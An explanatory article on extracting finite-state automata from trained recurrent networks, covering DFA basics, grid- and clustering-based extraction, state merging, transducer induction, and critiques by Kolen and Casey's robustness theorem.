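# Extracting finite-state automata from trained recurrent networks and transformers

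## What does it mean to extract an automaton from a neural network?

Automaton extraction methods take a trained neural network and produce a small abstract machine, with a finite set of states and labelled transitions between them, that is meant to behave like the network. These networks process sequences, such as the letters of a word or the events in a log. They compute with vectors of real numbers, which are hard for people to interpret. People can follow a finite machine by hand if it is small enough, and software can prove properties of it. Work on the subject began around 1990 and has mostly dealt with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a vector forward at each step. Transformers, the architecture of current large language models, carry no such vector and need separate treatment.

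### Automata and regular languages

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them (the empty string included), and a language is any set of strings. Take the alphabet {0, 1} and the language of all strings in which no two zeros stand side by side. The strings 0, 1011 and 01010 belong to it; 100 and 0010 do not. To decide whether a string belongs, one can read it from left to right and forget nearly all of it. All that matters is whether two adjacent zeros have already occurred and, if not, whether the last symbol was a zero. That leaves three situations, which become the states of a machine:

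| State | Situation | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | last symbol not a zero | B | A | yes |
| B | last symbol one zero | dead | A | yes |
| dead | two adjacent zeros have occurred | dead | dead | no |

The machine accepts the string 0110, passing through states A, B, A, A, B, and rejects 1001, passing through A, A, B, dead, dead. It is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, which has finitely many states, including one start state and some accepting states, and exactly one transition for each state and symbol. A language is regular if some DFA accepts all of its strings and no others.

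A Moore machine is like a DFA, except that each state has an output label instead of just accept or reject. The table above becomes a Moore machine that lists the legal next symbols at every point if we label state A "0 or 1 may follow", B "only 1 may follow" and the dead state "nothing may follow". *Neural Networks* (Forcada, 2002), a survey of the links between networks and automata, treats a DFA as a Moore machine whose only labels are yes and no, and where only the label output after the last input symbol counts.

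Many different DFAs accept the same language. One could split state A into "nothing read yet" and "last symbol was a 1" without changing which strings are accepted. To find the smallest machine, one needs to know when two prefixes may share a state, which is determined by a relation named after Anil Nerode. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) defines two prefixes u and v as equivalent for a language L if, for every continuation z, the string uz belongs to L exactly when vz does. In the running example, 1 and 0101 are equivalent because after either of them a continuation is legal exactly when it contains no 00 itself. The prefixes 1 and 10 are not equivalent, because appending 0 to them gives 10, which belongs to the language, and 100, which does not.

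The same test shows that three states are necessary. Each pair of prefixes from the empty string, 0 and 00 has a continuation that separates it. A DFA with only two states would send two of these prefixes to the same state, so it would give both the same answer on the continuation that separates them, and one answer would be wrong. The Myhill-Nerode theorem generalises this by showing that a language is regular exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The minimal DFA then has one state per class and is unique up to the names of its states. The language "some number of zeros, then equally many ones" has infinitely many classes, because a run of n ones separates a prefix of n zeros from a prefix of any other number of zeros, so no DFA accepts it.

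Uniqueness matters for extraction because two machines that look different accept the same language if and only if they reduce to the same minimal DFA, which standard algorithms can compute.

### A recurrent network as a machine with infinitely many states

A recurrent network applies one fixed function again and again:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)),  y(t) = g(h(t)).

Here x(t) is a vector that encodes the t-th symbol, h(t) is the hidden state after that symbol, and g turns a hidden state into an output. In Jeffrey Elman's simple recurrent network, f multiplies the old hidden state and the input by separate weight matrices, adds the results, and squashes every entry into a bounded range. Much of the early extraction work used second-order networks, which multiply hidden values by input values. With one input unit per symbol, this amounts to a separate weight matrix for each symbol.

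Put this beside the DFA, where the next state is a function of the present state and the symbol, and the verdict is a function of the state. The two have the same form. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, a thesis that reviews the field's first fifteen years, defines them in parallel, item by item, and Marzouk covers both with a single definition. They differ in the set of states, which for the DFA is a short list and for the network a region of a continuous space. (A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so strictly the network's states are finite in number too. But three numbers of 32 bits already allow 2^96 combinations, which is no help to anybody.)

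A toy network shows that a network can have infinitely many hidden states even when a three-state automaton recognizes the same language. Its hidden state consists of two numbers, z and d, which both start at 0. At each symbol, z becomes one tenth of its old value, plus 0.9 if the symbol is a 0. If the old value of z was above 0.5 and the symbol is a 0, d becomes 1 and stays there. The network accepts if d is 0 at the end, so it accepts exactly the strings without adjacent zeros. Yet z takes a new value for almost every string. After 010 it is 0.909, and after 0110 it is 0.9009. Its decimal digits give the string in reverse, with a 9 for every 0 and a 0 for every 1. The hidden state therefore records nearly the whole string, although acceptance depends on very little of that information.

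Extraction discards the surplus by treating many hidden states as one automaton state. In the toy network, state A covers all hidden states with d = 0 and z at most 0.1, state B covers those with d = 0 and z at least 0.9, and the dead state covers those with d = 1. From any point in A's region, the symbol 0 leads into B's region and the symbol 1 leads back into A's. The other transitions likewise take each whole region into a single region. Forcada allows the claim that a network behaves as a given finite machine only if the regions are disjoint, with one per state; the network starts in the start state's region; every transition carries the whole of one region into the region for the machine's next state; and the output is correct throughout each region. One can check by hand that the toy network meets these conditions. A trained network comes with no regions marked, so extraction methods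 either group the hidden states that the network visits or ignore its internals and query it on strings.

Networks also differ in what they output. An acceptor reads a whole string and then either accepts or rejects it, like a DFA. A next-symbol predictor outputs a score for every possible next symbol after each symbol it reads, like the Moore machine that lists legal successors. A predictor can be trained only on strings that belong to the language, which is also how language models are trained. One can turn a predictor into an acceptor by choosing a threshold and accepting a string if every symbol in it, and finally the end marker, scores above the threshold at its position. In the running example, a good predictor would give 0 a low score after a prefix that ends in 0, so any string containing 00 would be rejected at the second 0.

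### Where the idea came from

Finite automata and neural networks have a common origin. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised on-off neurons in 1943. Stephen Kleene showed in 1956 that the sets of input sequences such networks can recognise are the regular languages, and Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that any finite-state machine can be simulated by some network. Minsky's construction, as Forcada describes it, uses one unit for every pair of state and input symbol, which makes six for the running example, plus units for the outputs. These results establish what a network can represent, but not whether training on examples will find such a solution or how anyone would recognise it afterwards.

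David Servan-Schreiber, Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland took up both at the end of the 1980s. They first reported their work in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber et al., 1988) and described it more fully in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans et al., 1989). They trained a network with only three hidden units to predict the next letter, using 60,000 strings from a small grammar that psychologists used in experiments on human learning. Each letter occurs at two places in the grammar with different successors, so the network needs more than the current letter to predict the next one.

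With a threshold of 0.3, the trained network classified 70,000 random strings without an error. Only 0.3% of those strings were grammatical, so a network that rejected everything would have scored 99.7%. In a second test, which carries more weight, the network accepted all of another 20,000 strings drawn from the grammar. It also predicted the right successors at every step of grammatical strings more than 100 letters long, although no training string was longer than 30.

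Cleeremans and colleagues then recorded the hidden states and sorted them by similarity. The vectors fell into groups that matched the nodes of the grammar, regardless of the current letter. Within each group, they split further by the path that had led to the node, much as z in the toy network retains some information about earlier symbols. But networks with more hidden units than the task required could pass the same tests without their hidden states grouping cleanly by node. So correct behaviour does not imply that the hidden states form a distinct group for each state of the minimal DFA.

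A grouping of hidden states lacks the transitions that an automaton needs. Jacobsson traces the origin of extraction proper to this gap. Elman himself had complained that cluster analysis loses the order in which a network moves between its states. Within a few years, new methods recorded the transitions as well. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained acceptors on positive and negative examples and extracted an automaton from an optimised network. At the same conference, Giles, Miller and colleagues moved from known grammars to unknown ones in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. According to Jacobsson, the version of their method in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) became the most widely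 used of the early techniques.

Much of this work, and much since, relies on the same seven test languages, which Masaru Tomita published in 1982:

| Tomita language | Strings that belong to it | States in the minimal DFA (dead state included) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | only ones | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no odd run of ones directly followed by an odd run of zeros | 5 |
| 4 | no three consecutive zeros | 4 |
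| 5 | an even number of zeros and an even number of ones | 4 |
| 6 | number of zeros minus number of ones divisible by 3 | 3 |
| 7 | a block of zeros, then ones, then zeros, then ones, any of them possibly empty | 5 |

The running example is a variant of the fourth Tomita language that forbids two consecutive zeros instead of three. The Tomita languages are useful because the correct automaton for each is known in advance, so anyone can check an extracted machine against it. But none of the seven needs more than five states, so a method that succeeds on all of them may still fail on a machine with fifty.

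### Target, network and machine

Every extraction experiment of this kind involves three objects, and conflating them has caused much confusion in the literature. The target is the language or automaton that generated the training data. The trained network is the result of training, including any mistakes it makes. The extracted machine is the output of the extraction method. Comparing each pair answers a different question.

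Comparing the network with the target shows how well training worked, and it may have worked badly even if the target is regular. In a second experiment, Cleeremans and colleagues used a grammar in which the last letter depends on the first and the stretch in between is the same in both cases. After training on 2.4 million letters, a network with 15 hidden units still predicted both endings regardless of the first letter. The experimenters then made the probabilities in the middle stretch depend slightly on the first letter. A network trained on this version got the last letter right in 66.9% of trials and wrong in 11.3%, and was undecided in the rest. A DFA for the target keeps track of the first letter for as long as necessary, so a correct description of the first network would have to differ from it by losing that information.

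Fidelity is the agreement between the extracted machine and the network, and it determines whether the machine describes the network. The remaining comparison, between the machine and the target, shows whether the procedure as a whole has recovered the grammar, but a machine can match the target well and still describe the network wrongly. Suppose a network for the running example handles short strings correctly but accepts 00 whenever twenty ones come before it. An extraction method that returns the three-state DFA has found the target exactly but missed the network's error.

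Jacobsson reports that the machines Giles and colleagues extracted sometimes generalised better than the networks they came from. This is welcome if the aim is to learn a grammar from data, with the network as an intermediate step, but it is an error of the method if the aim is to understand the network. Jacobsson compares such a method to a medical instrument that shows the patient as already cured.

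An extracted machine can score high on fidelity even if it matches the target language rather than the network. If a network agrees with its target on 99% of the test strings, a machine identical to the target scores 99% fidelity on those strings without reproducing any of the network's mistakes. Early studies mostly used networks that had learned their languages nearly perfectly, and Jacobsson's review found none that had measured fidelity separately from accuracy on the target. Their high scores are therefore decent evidence that extraction can recover small grammars, but much weaker evidence that it shows how a particular network behaves on strings it gets wrong.

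Which comparison matters depends on why someone wants the machine. Jacobsson lists four reasons: to obtain a model of the domain that produced the data, to explain the network, to verify it against requirements, and to find errors that point to better architectures. Only the first does not require fidelity to the network. Recent interest leans towards the other three. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) attributes this interest to the need to interpret or verify networks. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) names credit scoring and medical diagnosis as fields where a model may need validation before use. Such fields usually have no known target to compare with, so the machine can only be checked against the network's own answers.

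## How are automata recovered by grouping hidden states?

The oldest extraction methods treat hidden states that lie close together as one state of the automaton, assuming that the network handles them alike. Jacobsson found that nearly all of these methods share four steps: they divide the space of hidden states into groups, run strings through the network to see which groups it passes through, build an automaton from the observed transitions, and minimize it. The methods differ in how they draw the groups and in what they do when a group does not behave like a state.

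### The procedure on a small example

Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned the running example, the strings without adjacent zeros. Running it on 0110 and 1000110 and recording the hidden state after every prefix gives twelve vectors (the numbers are invented):

| Prefix read | Hidden state | Network's verdict | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.10, 0.20) | accept | P |
| 0 | (0.82, 0.15) | accept | Q |
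| 01 | (0.14, 0.31) | accept | P |
| 011 | (0.08, 0.19) | accept | P |
| 0110 | (0.79, 0.22) | accept | Q |
| 1 | (0.12, 0.24) | accept | P |
| 10 | (0.85, 0.18) | accept | Q |
| 100 | (0.72, 0.91) | reject | R |
| 1000 | (0.77, 0.95) | reject | R |
| 10001 | (0.30, 0.88) | reject | S |
| 100011 | (0.21, 0.93) | reject | S |
| 1000110 | (0.70, 0.86) | reject | R |

The groups in the last column come from cutting each coordinate at 0.5, which divides the square into four quadrants. Transitions follow from consecutive prefixes. The prefix 10 lies in Q and 100 lies in R, so the symbol 0 leads from Q to R. The two strings contain eleven such steps:

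| Group | Next group on 0 | Next group on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q (3 times) | P (twice) | yes |
| Q | R (once) | P (once) | yes |
| R | R (once) | S (once) | no |
| S | R (once) | S (once) | no |

Every entry has exactly one value, so this is already a DFA, but it has one more state than it needs. R and S both reject, and every transition out of them leads back to R or S, so no continuation distinguishes them and minimization merges them into the dead state. P and Q stay separate because another 0 leads to acceptance from P and to rejection from Q. The result is the three-state machine of the running example.

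The invented network keeps track of the last symbol even after two adjacent zeros, when that symbol no longer matters, so its hidden states form four groups. Real networks often keep similar unnecessary distinctions. Jacobsson reports that Giles and colleagues found clustering typically yields a machine larger than the minimal one at first, and most methods therefore end with minimization.

### Equal intervals and breadth-first search

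Giles and colleagues divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. Each grid cell combines one interval from every unit, so N units give q^N cells. Two units at q = 2 give the four quadrants above. Ten units give 1,024 cells at q = 2 and 59,049 at q = 3.

The network visits only a small fraction of these cells, and the method finds them by breadth-first search. The search starts from the network's initial hidden state and applies every symbol to it. If the resulting vector falls into a new cell, the cell becomes a state and the vector represents it. If the vector falls into a known cell, the search records the transition and stops following that path. The search ends when every discovered cell has a transition for every symbol, which in the example takes eight evaluations of the network (four cells, two symbols).

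The resulting machine is always complete and deterministic, but only because the search tries a single vector per cell. Another vector in the same cell might move to a different cell, and the search would miss it. In an illustration by Jacobsson, one cell spans the boundary between acceptance and rejection, and the algorithm labels the whole cell by the first vector the search finds there.

Giles and colleagues suggested starting at q = 2 and raising q until the automaton classifies the training strings correctly. This rule compares the automaton with the target rather than with the network, so it favours accuracy over fidelity. Omlin, Giles and Miller took it as a sign that the network generalises well if the automata for increasing q all reduce to the same minimal DFA. This check needs no separate test strings.

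Breadth-first search also feeds the network strings that never occur in use. Jacobsson tried it on a network that predicts the next letter in random sequences of the syllables ba, dii and guuu. Because the search tries every letter after every other, it returned many states that the network never enters on real sequences. The alternative is sampling, which runs the network on strings from its own domain and records the transitions, as in the worked example. Sampling limits the machine to relevant states, but some transitions may never occur in the sample and others may contradict each other.

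### Clustering, and the number of groups

Clustering algorithms, unlike a fixed grid, place the groups where the hidden-state vectors lie, and the number of groups need not grow with the number of hidden units. K-means, the most common choice, picks k centres, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Jacobsson reports that Zeng and colleagues introduced k-means to automaton extraction in 1993 and ran a breadth-first search from the centres.

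Hierarchical clustering starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest pair of groups. Alquezar and Sanfeliu stopped merging when the next merger would have made the machine inconsistent. Self-organizing maps resemble k-means, except that the centres are linked in a fixed layout and moving one also moves its neighbours. Jacobsson listed eight ways to divide the space, including intervals and several rarer techniques, and found no study that compared them for extraction.

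K-means requires a choice of k. In *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues (2017) build a DFA for each k and keep the smallest k whose DFA agrees with the network on more than 99% of validation strings. Unlike the stopping rule for q, this rule measures fidelity. It gave perfect DFAs for two small languages. For one of them, the strings that end in 100, the hidden states formed five distinct clusters, but the minimal DFA has four states, so the clusters were again finer than necessary.

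Cohen and colleagues also trained a network on a simplified grammar of English word classes and extracted a DFA with 99.6% accuracy. The DFA accepts "The the boy stands", which the grammar forbids. They treat such sentences as errors of the network and suggest retraining on them. But their rule for choosing k allows the DFA to disagree with the network on up to 1% of strings, so the clustering could also have caused the mistake. Testing the network on the sentence would show which was responsible.

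Grouping hidden states does not require a known grammar. In *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019) clustered the hidden states of an LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory cells. They applied the method to artificial grammars and to sequences from electrical diagrams. Nobody knew the true automaton for the diagrams, so human experts had to judge the result.

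### When one group leads to two

A conflict arises when two vectors in the same group move to different groups on the same symbol. The machine built from the groups is then nondeterministic, even though the network is deterministic. For example, k-means with k = 2 separates the twelve vectors above by their second coordinate, which puts P and Q in the same group. From this group, the symbol 0 leads back into the group three times and into the rejecting group once.

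The usual remedy for conflicting transitions is a majority vote, which keeps the most frequent one. Schellhammer and colleagues introduced it in 1998, in work on predicting natural language. They also sent all transitions missing from the sample to an extra "rescue state" so that the machine could process any input. In the example, the vote is three to one for staying in the accepting group, so the resulting machine never leaves that group and accepts every string, including those with adjacent zeros. Majority voting assumes that the less frequent transition is noise, but here that transition is required to reject those strings.

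Cohen and colleagues found no conflicts in any of their experiments. They attribute this to the continuity of the network's transition function, which maps nearby vectors to nearby vectors. Continuity makes conflicts less likely but doesn't rule them out, because two nearby vectors may land on opposite sides of a border between groups. Their networks had also learned simple languages almost perfectly.

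In a broader 2017 evaluation, Wang and colleagues trained ten second-order networks for each of the seven Tomita languages, using strings of 3 to 15 symbols and a different random initial hidden state for each network. They then ran k-means on the hidden states with every k from 3 to 15, kept the most frequent transitions, and minimized the resulting automaton. This gave 130 extractions per language, and an extraction counted as a success if its DFA classified every test string correctly. The success rate averaged 75%, ranging from 50% on Tomita 3 to 100% on Tomita 1.

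Most problems occurred when k was small. Below 8, the extracted machines were often poor, and their quality varied widely from run to run on all languages except Tomita 1 and 2. Some of these failures follow from the design. The networks never saw strings shorter than three symbols, so the machines extracted for Tomita 3 have six states instead of five, and k = 3 gives too few groups for five or six states. Larger networks tolerated more values of k. With a large enough k, the initial hidden state hardly mattered, which Wang and colleagues offer as an answer to doubts about whether the groups are real.

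This experiment counts an extraction as successful if the DFA agrees with the target language, even if it disagrees with the network. After 40 to 70 passes through the training data, the network for Tomita 4 classified all short test strings correctly but less than 1% of strings of length 200. The DFA extracted from it classified all the long strings correctly, so it disagreed with the network on more than 99% of them.

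Even an imperfect extracted DFA could classify long strings more accurately than its network. Wang and colleagues extracted DFAs from networks with nine hidden units trained on Tomita 3 and 4, and these DFAs scored 93% and 98% on short strings. On longer strings, the networks made more mistakes and the DFAs made fewer. Their explanation is that nearly all long strings lie outside these two languages, and the faulty DFAs still reject most of them.

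### Splitting groups where they conflict

Conflicts also show where a grouping is too coarse. Jacobsson's own method, CrySSMEx (the Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor), uses them to improve the partition, and it needs neither q nor k. It starts with all recorded hidden states in one group and then repeats these steps:

1. Build a machine from the recorded steps, with a probability for each transition and output.
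2. In each group whose output or next group is uncertain, select the input symbol with the most uncertainty. Label the vectors that received this symbol by what followed.
3. Split the group so that vectors with different labels fall into different groups.
4. Merge groups that no recorded continuation separates.

The loop ends when every probability is zero or one. In the two-group example, it would resolve the conflict on 0 by separating (0.85, 0.18), which leads to rejection, from the three vectors near (0.10, 0.20), which do not. This restores the distinction between P and Q that the majority vote erased. A group may also contain regions far apart if the network behaves the same way in both.

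Jacobsson tested this on 100 networks with two hidden units that had learned to predict strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n from 1 to 10. All 100 extractions gave an eleven-state machine that reproduced the network's outputs on these strings. An equal-interval grid typically needed at least 40 intervals per unit to do the same, and its machines had 25 to 70 states.

He also extracted a 19-state machine from an untrained network with 1,000 hidden units and over a million weights. For all 10,000 recorded inputs, the machine correctly reproduced whether the network's output rose or fell. He notes that this is less impressive than it sounds, because the weights were small and random, and such a network soon forgets old inputs. With larger weights, the number of states sometimes kept growing with no sign of stopping.

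Other failures came from the data. With only ten strings of each length instead of 200, the algorithm could get stuck in a loop of splits and merges that undid each other. On chaotic systems, where tiny differences between states grow over time, the number of groups grew exponentially with each round, although the intermediate machines did predict further ahead.

A deterministic machine may also be too large to read. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a variant of CrySSMEx to a network that predicts the next word in a language of 30 words. The network's 1,000 recurrent units have fixed random connections, and only the later layers learn. After one round, the extracted machine had five states and showed that the network handled sentences with nouns in unfamiliar roles by predicting "that" after almost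 every noun. The algorithm took 38 rounds to reach a deterministic machine. The later machines matched the network more closely but were very difficult to read.

### Merging the nodes of a prefix tree

Another approach starts with the finest possible grouping and only merges. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) begins with a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every prefix of every string in a sample. Each state is labeled with the network's hidden state after reading that prefix and with whether the network accepts it. The tree matches the network on the sample but rejects every string outside it.

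The algorithm merges two states if the network accepts both of their prefixes or rejects both, and the cosine of the angle between their hidden states exceeds 1 − κ, where κ is a small tolerance, usually 0.01. In the running example, the empty prefix has the vector (0.10, 0.20) and the prefix 1 has (0.12, 0.24). These vectors point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1 and the states merge. The transition on 1 between them becomes a loop, and the automaton can now read any number of leading 1s. The prefix 10001, with the vector (0.30, 0.88), has a cosine of 0.991 with the empty prefix, which is also above the threshold, but the network rejects 10001 and accepts the empty prefix, so their states stay separate.

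Merrill and Tsilivis justify the threshold with an idealised network in which every hidden unit has saturated at +1 or −1. Two saturated vectors that differ in m of d units have a cosine similarity of (d − 2m)/d. Their networks had 100 hidden units, so two different saturated vectors have a cosine similarity of at most 0.98, and κ = 0.01 keeps them separate.

They tested the method on simple recurrent networks that had learned the Tomita languages perfectly. With 300 strings in the prefix tree, it recovered the correct DFA for Tomita 1 to 6 in all five runs. For Tomita 7, it recovered the correct DFA in three of the five runs, and average accuracy was 99.62%. A k-means baseline with k = 20 and majority voting did equally well on the first six languages but reached only 57.35% on Tomita 7. The low score is probably due more to this particular baseline than to k-means in general, since Wang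 and colleagues recovered every Tomita language in at least half of their k-means extractions.

Setting κ too loosely does much more harm than setting it too strictly. On Tomita 2, κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the machine accepted only the empty string. A very strict κ left many redundant states, but the machine was correct and minimization reduced it to the right size. The same applies to the number of clusters. Minimization can merge equivalent states but cannot separate states that were wrongly grouped together, so it is safer to start with too many groups, provided the sample is large enough to show the transitions out of each.

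Merrill and Tsilivis also found that continuing to train a network after it reaches perfect accuracy helps extraction. Their networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two passes through the training data. For Tomita 6, a network trained for 20 passes yielded the correct automaton from far fewer strings than one trained for two, although both classified the test strings perfectly. For Tomita 1 to 6, the number of states left after merging, before minimization, also tended to fall as training continued, with some sudden increases. They call this decline "implicit merging" and speculate that growing weights push the hidden units towards saturation, so that vectors for the same state converge.

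### From acceptors to transducers

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) applies the same procedure to real vocabulary. It extracts finite-state transducers, which are automata that also emit output on each transition. A transducer can therefore rewrite one string as another, such as turning "run" plus grammatical tags into "runs". Experts still write transducers by hand for devices with little computing power, which takes about forty hours for one language.

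Ginn and colleagues first align the letters of each input and output word, then train a simple recurrent network to produce the next piece of output. A penalty on large weight matrices makes the network more likely to settle into stable states, which is a mild way of training it to cluster its hidden states. They run the network on the training words and on synthetic ones, group the hidden states with k-means, and keep the most common transition for each symbol. If two conflicting transitions both occur often enough, the researchers train a small classifier to split the group. They adapted this idea from a method that refines its partition while querying the network.

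They compared the results with OSTIA, a classical algorithm that builds a prefix tree from the word pairs and merges its states, without using a network. In their inflection results, the network-derived transducer got more unseen words right than either version of OSTIA in 21 of the 22 languages, all but Swahili. For Tajik it scored 93.8%, the same as the transducer written by experts, while OSTIA got none right. For Tagalog it scored 38.3%, while the experts' transducer scored 77.8%. These scores measure how well the transducers inflect words, not how closely they match the network.

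The method did less well at converting spelling to pronunciation and at modernising historical spelling. In both tasks, the correct output for a letter can depend on later letters, which a network reading from left to right has not yet seen.

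## Are the extracted states in the network or in the observer's partition?

Any division of the recorded hidden-state vectors into finitely many groups gives a finite list of states, so grouping always yields some machine, even if the network itself does not have those states. Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, argued that the states may exist only in the partition the researcher chose.

### Nearby hidden states that separate later

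Kolen starts from the automata-theory definition of a state, under which two states are the same exactly when they produce the same outputs for every possible future input. This is Nerode's test for prefixes, applied to hidden states. Clustering instead groups hidden vectors by how close together they lie. The two tests agree only if nearby vectors also lead to the same outputs on future inputs.

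One of Kolen's illustrations is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the digit before the decimal point. An observer writes A, B or C for the lower, middle or upper third of the range. From 0.1, the rule leads to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and back to 0.2. From 0.101, it leads to 0.202, 0.404, 0.808 and 0.616, and the observer writes the same letters. But the gap between the two sequences doubles at every step, and after eight steps the numbers are 0.6 and 0.856, which the observer records as B and C. Halving the initial gap would delay the split by only about one step. Because the observer sees A followed sometimes by A and sometimes by B, the rule looks like a nondeterministic machine with three states, although it is deterministic.

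Recurrent networks can behave in the same way. Kolen ran a network with three recurrent units from a thousand starting vectors in a ball of radius 0.01. The network outputs A if the first unit is negative and B otherwise. By the seventh step, the vectors lay on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region in which the network's state moves. Continuity, which Cohen and colleagues credited for the absence of conflicts, limits how far two vectors can separate in one step, but not over many. A finer partition therefore only postpones the conflict. Kolen adds that it is very hard to distinguish a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

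The example refutes the general assumption that close hidden states are equivalent, but it doesn't show that extraction fails on networks that have learned a regular language. Kolen's network receives no changing input. A DFA that keeps reading the same symbol must return to an earlier state within as many steps as it has states, and from then on it repeats. The chaotic network never settles into such a cycle, so there was no finite automaton to find. Sensitivity is also harmless if it only separates hidden states within a region whose points all give the same future outputs.

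Kolen himself exempts engineers who train a network only to obtain an automaton and then discard the network.

### One moving point, two classes of language

Kolen's other argument concerns the observer. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, Kolen and Pollack (1993) imagine a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes r or l, depending on which side of a dividing line the dot is on. Each turn of the wheel gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and at a constant speed the two runs differ in length by at most one.

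Wheels of many different speeds together produce the strings rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ and rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ for every n. No DFA accepts exactly these strings, for the same reason that none accepts "some number of zeros, then equally many ones". The language is context-free, which means a machine with a stack can recognise it. If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, labelled r, c and l, the strings consist of three runs of nearly equal length. The language is then context-sensitive and a single stack is no longer enough to recognise it, although the wheels have not changed.

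A wheel with one fixed speed produces at most three different strings of this kind in the two-region case, so the example pools many wheels. Kolen and Pollack also describe a single deterministic system whose rotation speed drifts chaotically and which produces the same patterns. They conclude that neither the number of states nor the class of language is an objective property of a physical system.

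The observer of a trained acceptor has less freedom, because the task fixes the input symbols and the output threshold, and these determine which strings the network accepts. Whether that language is regular does not depend on how the observer divides the hidden states. But a researcher who turns a next-symbol predictor into an acceptor chooses the threshold, and different thresholds can give different languages. The argument also applies to clusters of hidden states that nobody has checked against the network's outputs.

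### Clusters without learning

Hidden states can also form clusters before a network has learned anything. In *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, Kolen (1994) gave random weights to networks with two hidden units and ran them on all strings of up to eight letters from the grammar that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used. The hidden states clustered by the last two letters. In this grammar the last two letters determine the current node, so the clusters matched the nodes without any training.

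The explanation is contraction, the opposite of the spreading in the chaotic network. Each symbol maps the whole space of hidden states into a smaller region. If these regions do not overlap, the latest symbol determines the region, the symbol before it determines a smaller region inside that one, and so on. The number z in the running example's toy network works this way, so its digits give the string in reverse.

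Kolen points out that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues published a cluster diagram of their untrained network, and that its states were already grouped by the most recent input letter. In his view, training mainly changes how the output layer maps these clusters to outputs.

This account covers only automata whose state depends on the last few symbols. The fifth Tomita language requires an even number of zeros and an even number of ones in the whole string. A contracting network pushes the hidden states of two long strings together if they end the same way, even if one has an even number of zeros and the other an odd number. Random contraction cannot produce the right clusters for this language, so finding them in a trained network is better evidence of learning.

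### What robustness to noise requires

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, supported extraction by proving that a network that performs a finite-state computation robustly must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal DFA. According to the survey chapter *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, this means that each DFA state must have its own closed set of hidden states. These sets must not overlap, and each must have a nonempty interior, so it cannot consist only of isolated points.

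The theorem depends on what "robustly" means. In Casey's setting, as *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) describes it, an error smaller than some bound ε may disturb the hidden state at every step, as rounding does on a digital computer. The network accepts a string if the disturbed path ends in a closed accept region, and rejects it if the path ends in a closed reject region.

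If a network classifies every string correctly despite any errors smaller than ε in its hidden state, then prefixes that need different DFA states must have hidden states at least ε apart. Suppose the hidden states after two prefixes u and v were less than ε apart. An error at the end of u could then turn the first hidden state into the second, and the network would process any continuation z as it would after v. Since the network must still classify uz correctly, uz and vz are either both in the language or both outside it, so u and v do not need different DFA states.

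A bounded space can hold only finitely many such points. For example, a unit square can hold at most 154 points if every pair is at least 0.1 apart. A network that has two hidden units with values between 0 and 1 and tolerates every error below 0.1 therefore cannot implement a minimal DFA with more than 154 states. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, any language that such a network recognises is regular.

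Casey had included this last consequence as a corollary, but the proof was faulty. Casey (1998) explains in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* that the corollary's proof relied on the proof of the main theorem, which was more general than the theorem as worded. The correction states the theorem in the more general form the corollary needs and proves the corollary again, so the conclusion stands.

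Casey's result also requires noise with a firm upper bound. Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize arbitrary regular languages*, consider noise that can reach a large part of the state space, even if large errors are rare. Under such noise, the network also cannot recognize many regular languages, because an occasional large error can move the hidden state into the wrong region, and over a long enough string such errors will occur.

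The theorem does not establish whether a particular trained network is robust. A network can classify all test strings correctly while relying on tiny differences between hidden states that slightly larger rounding errors would erase. It may also have learned a language that is not regular. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe networks that predict context-free and context-sensitive languages using hidden states that are still changing rather than stable regions. Even in a robust network, the set for one DFA state may consist of several separate pieces rather than one cluster.

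### States that last only a few symbols

Tiňo and colleagues studied how small networks hold a state while the same symbol repeats. In the running example, the symbol 1 leads from state A back to A. In their trained networks, a loop like this was usually an attractive fixed point, a hidden state that the symbol leaves unchanged and that nearby hidden states move towards. If a repeated symbol takes the automaton through a cycle of several states, the network's hidden state typically settles into a cycle of the same length. Tiňo and colleagues found a cycle of length five in a network with three recurrent units.

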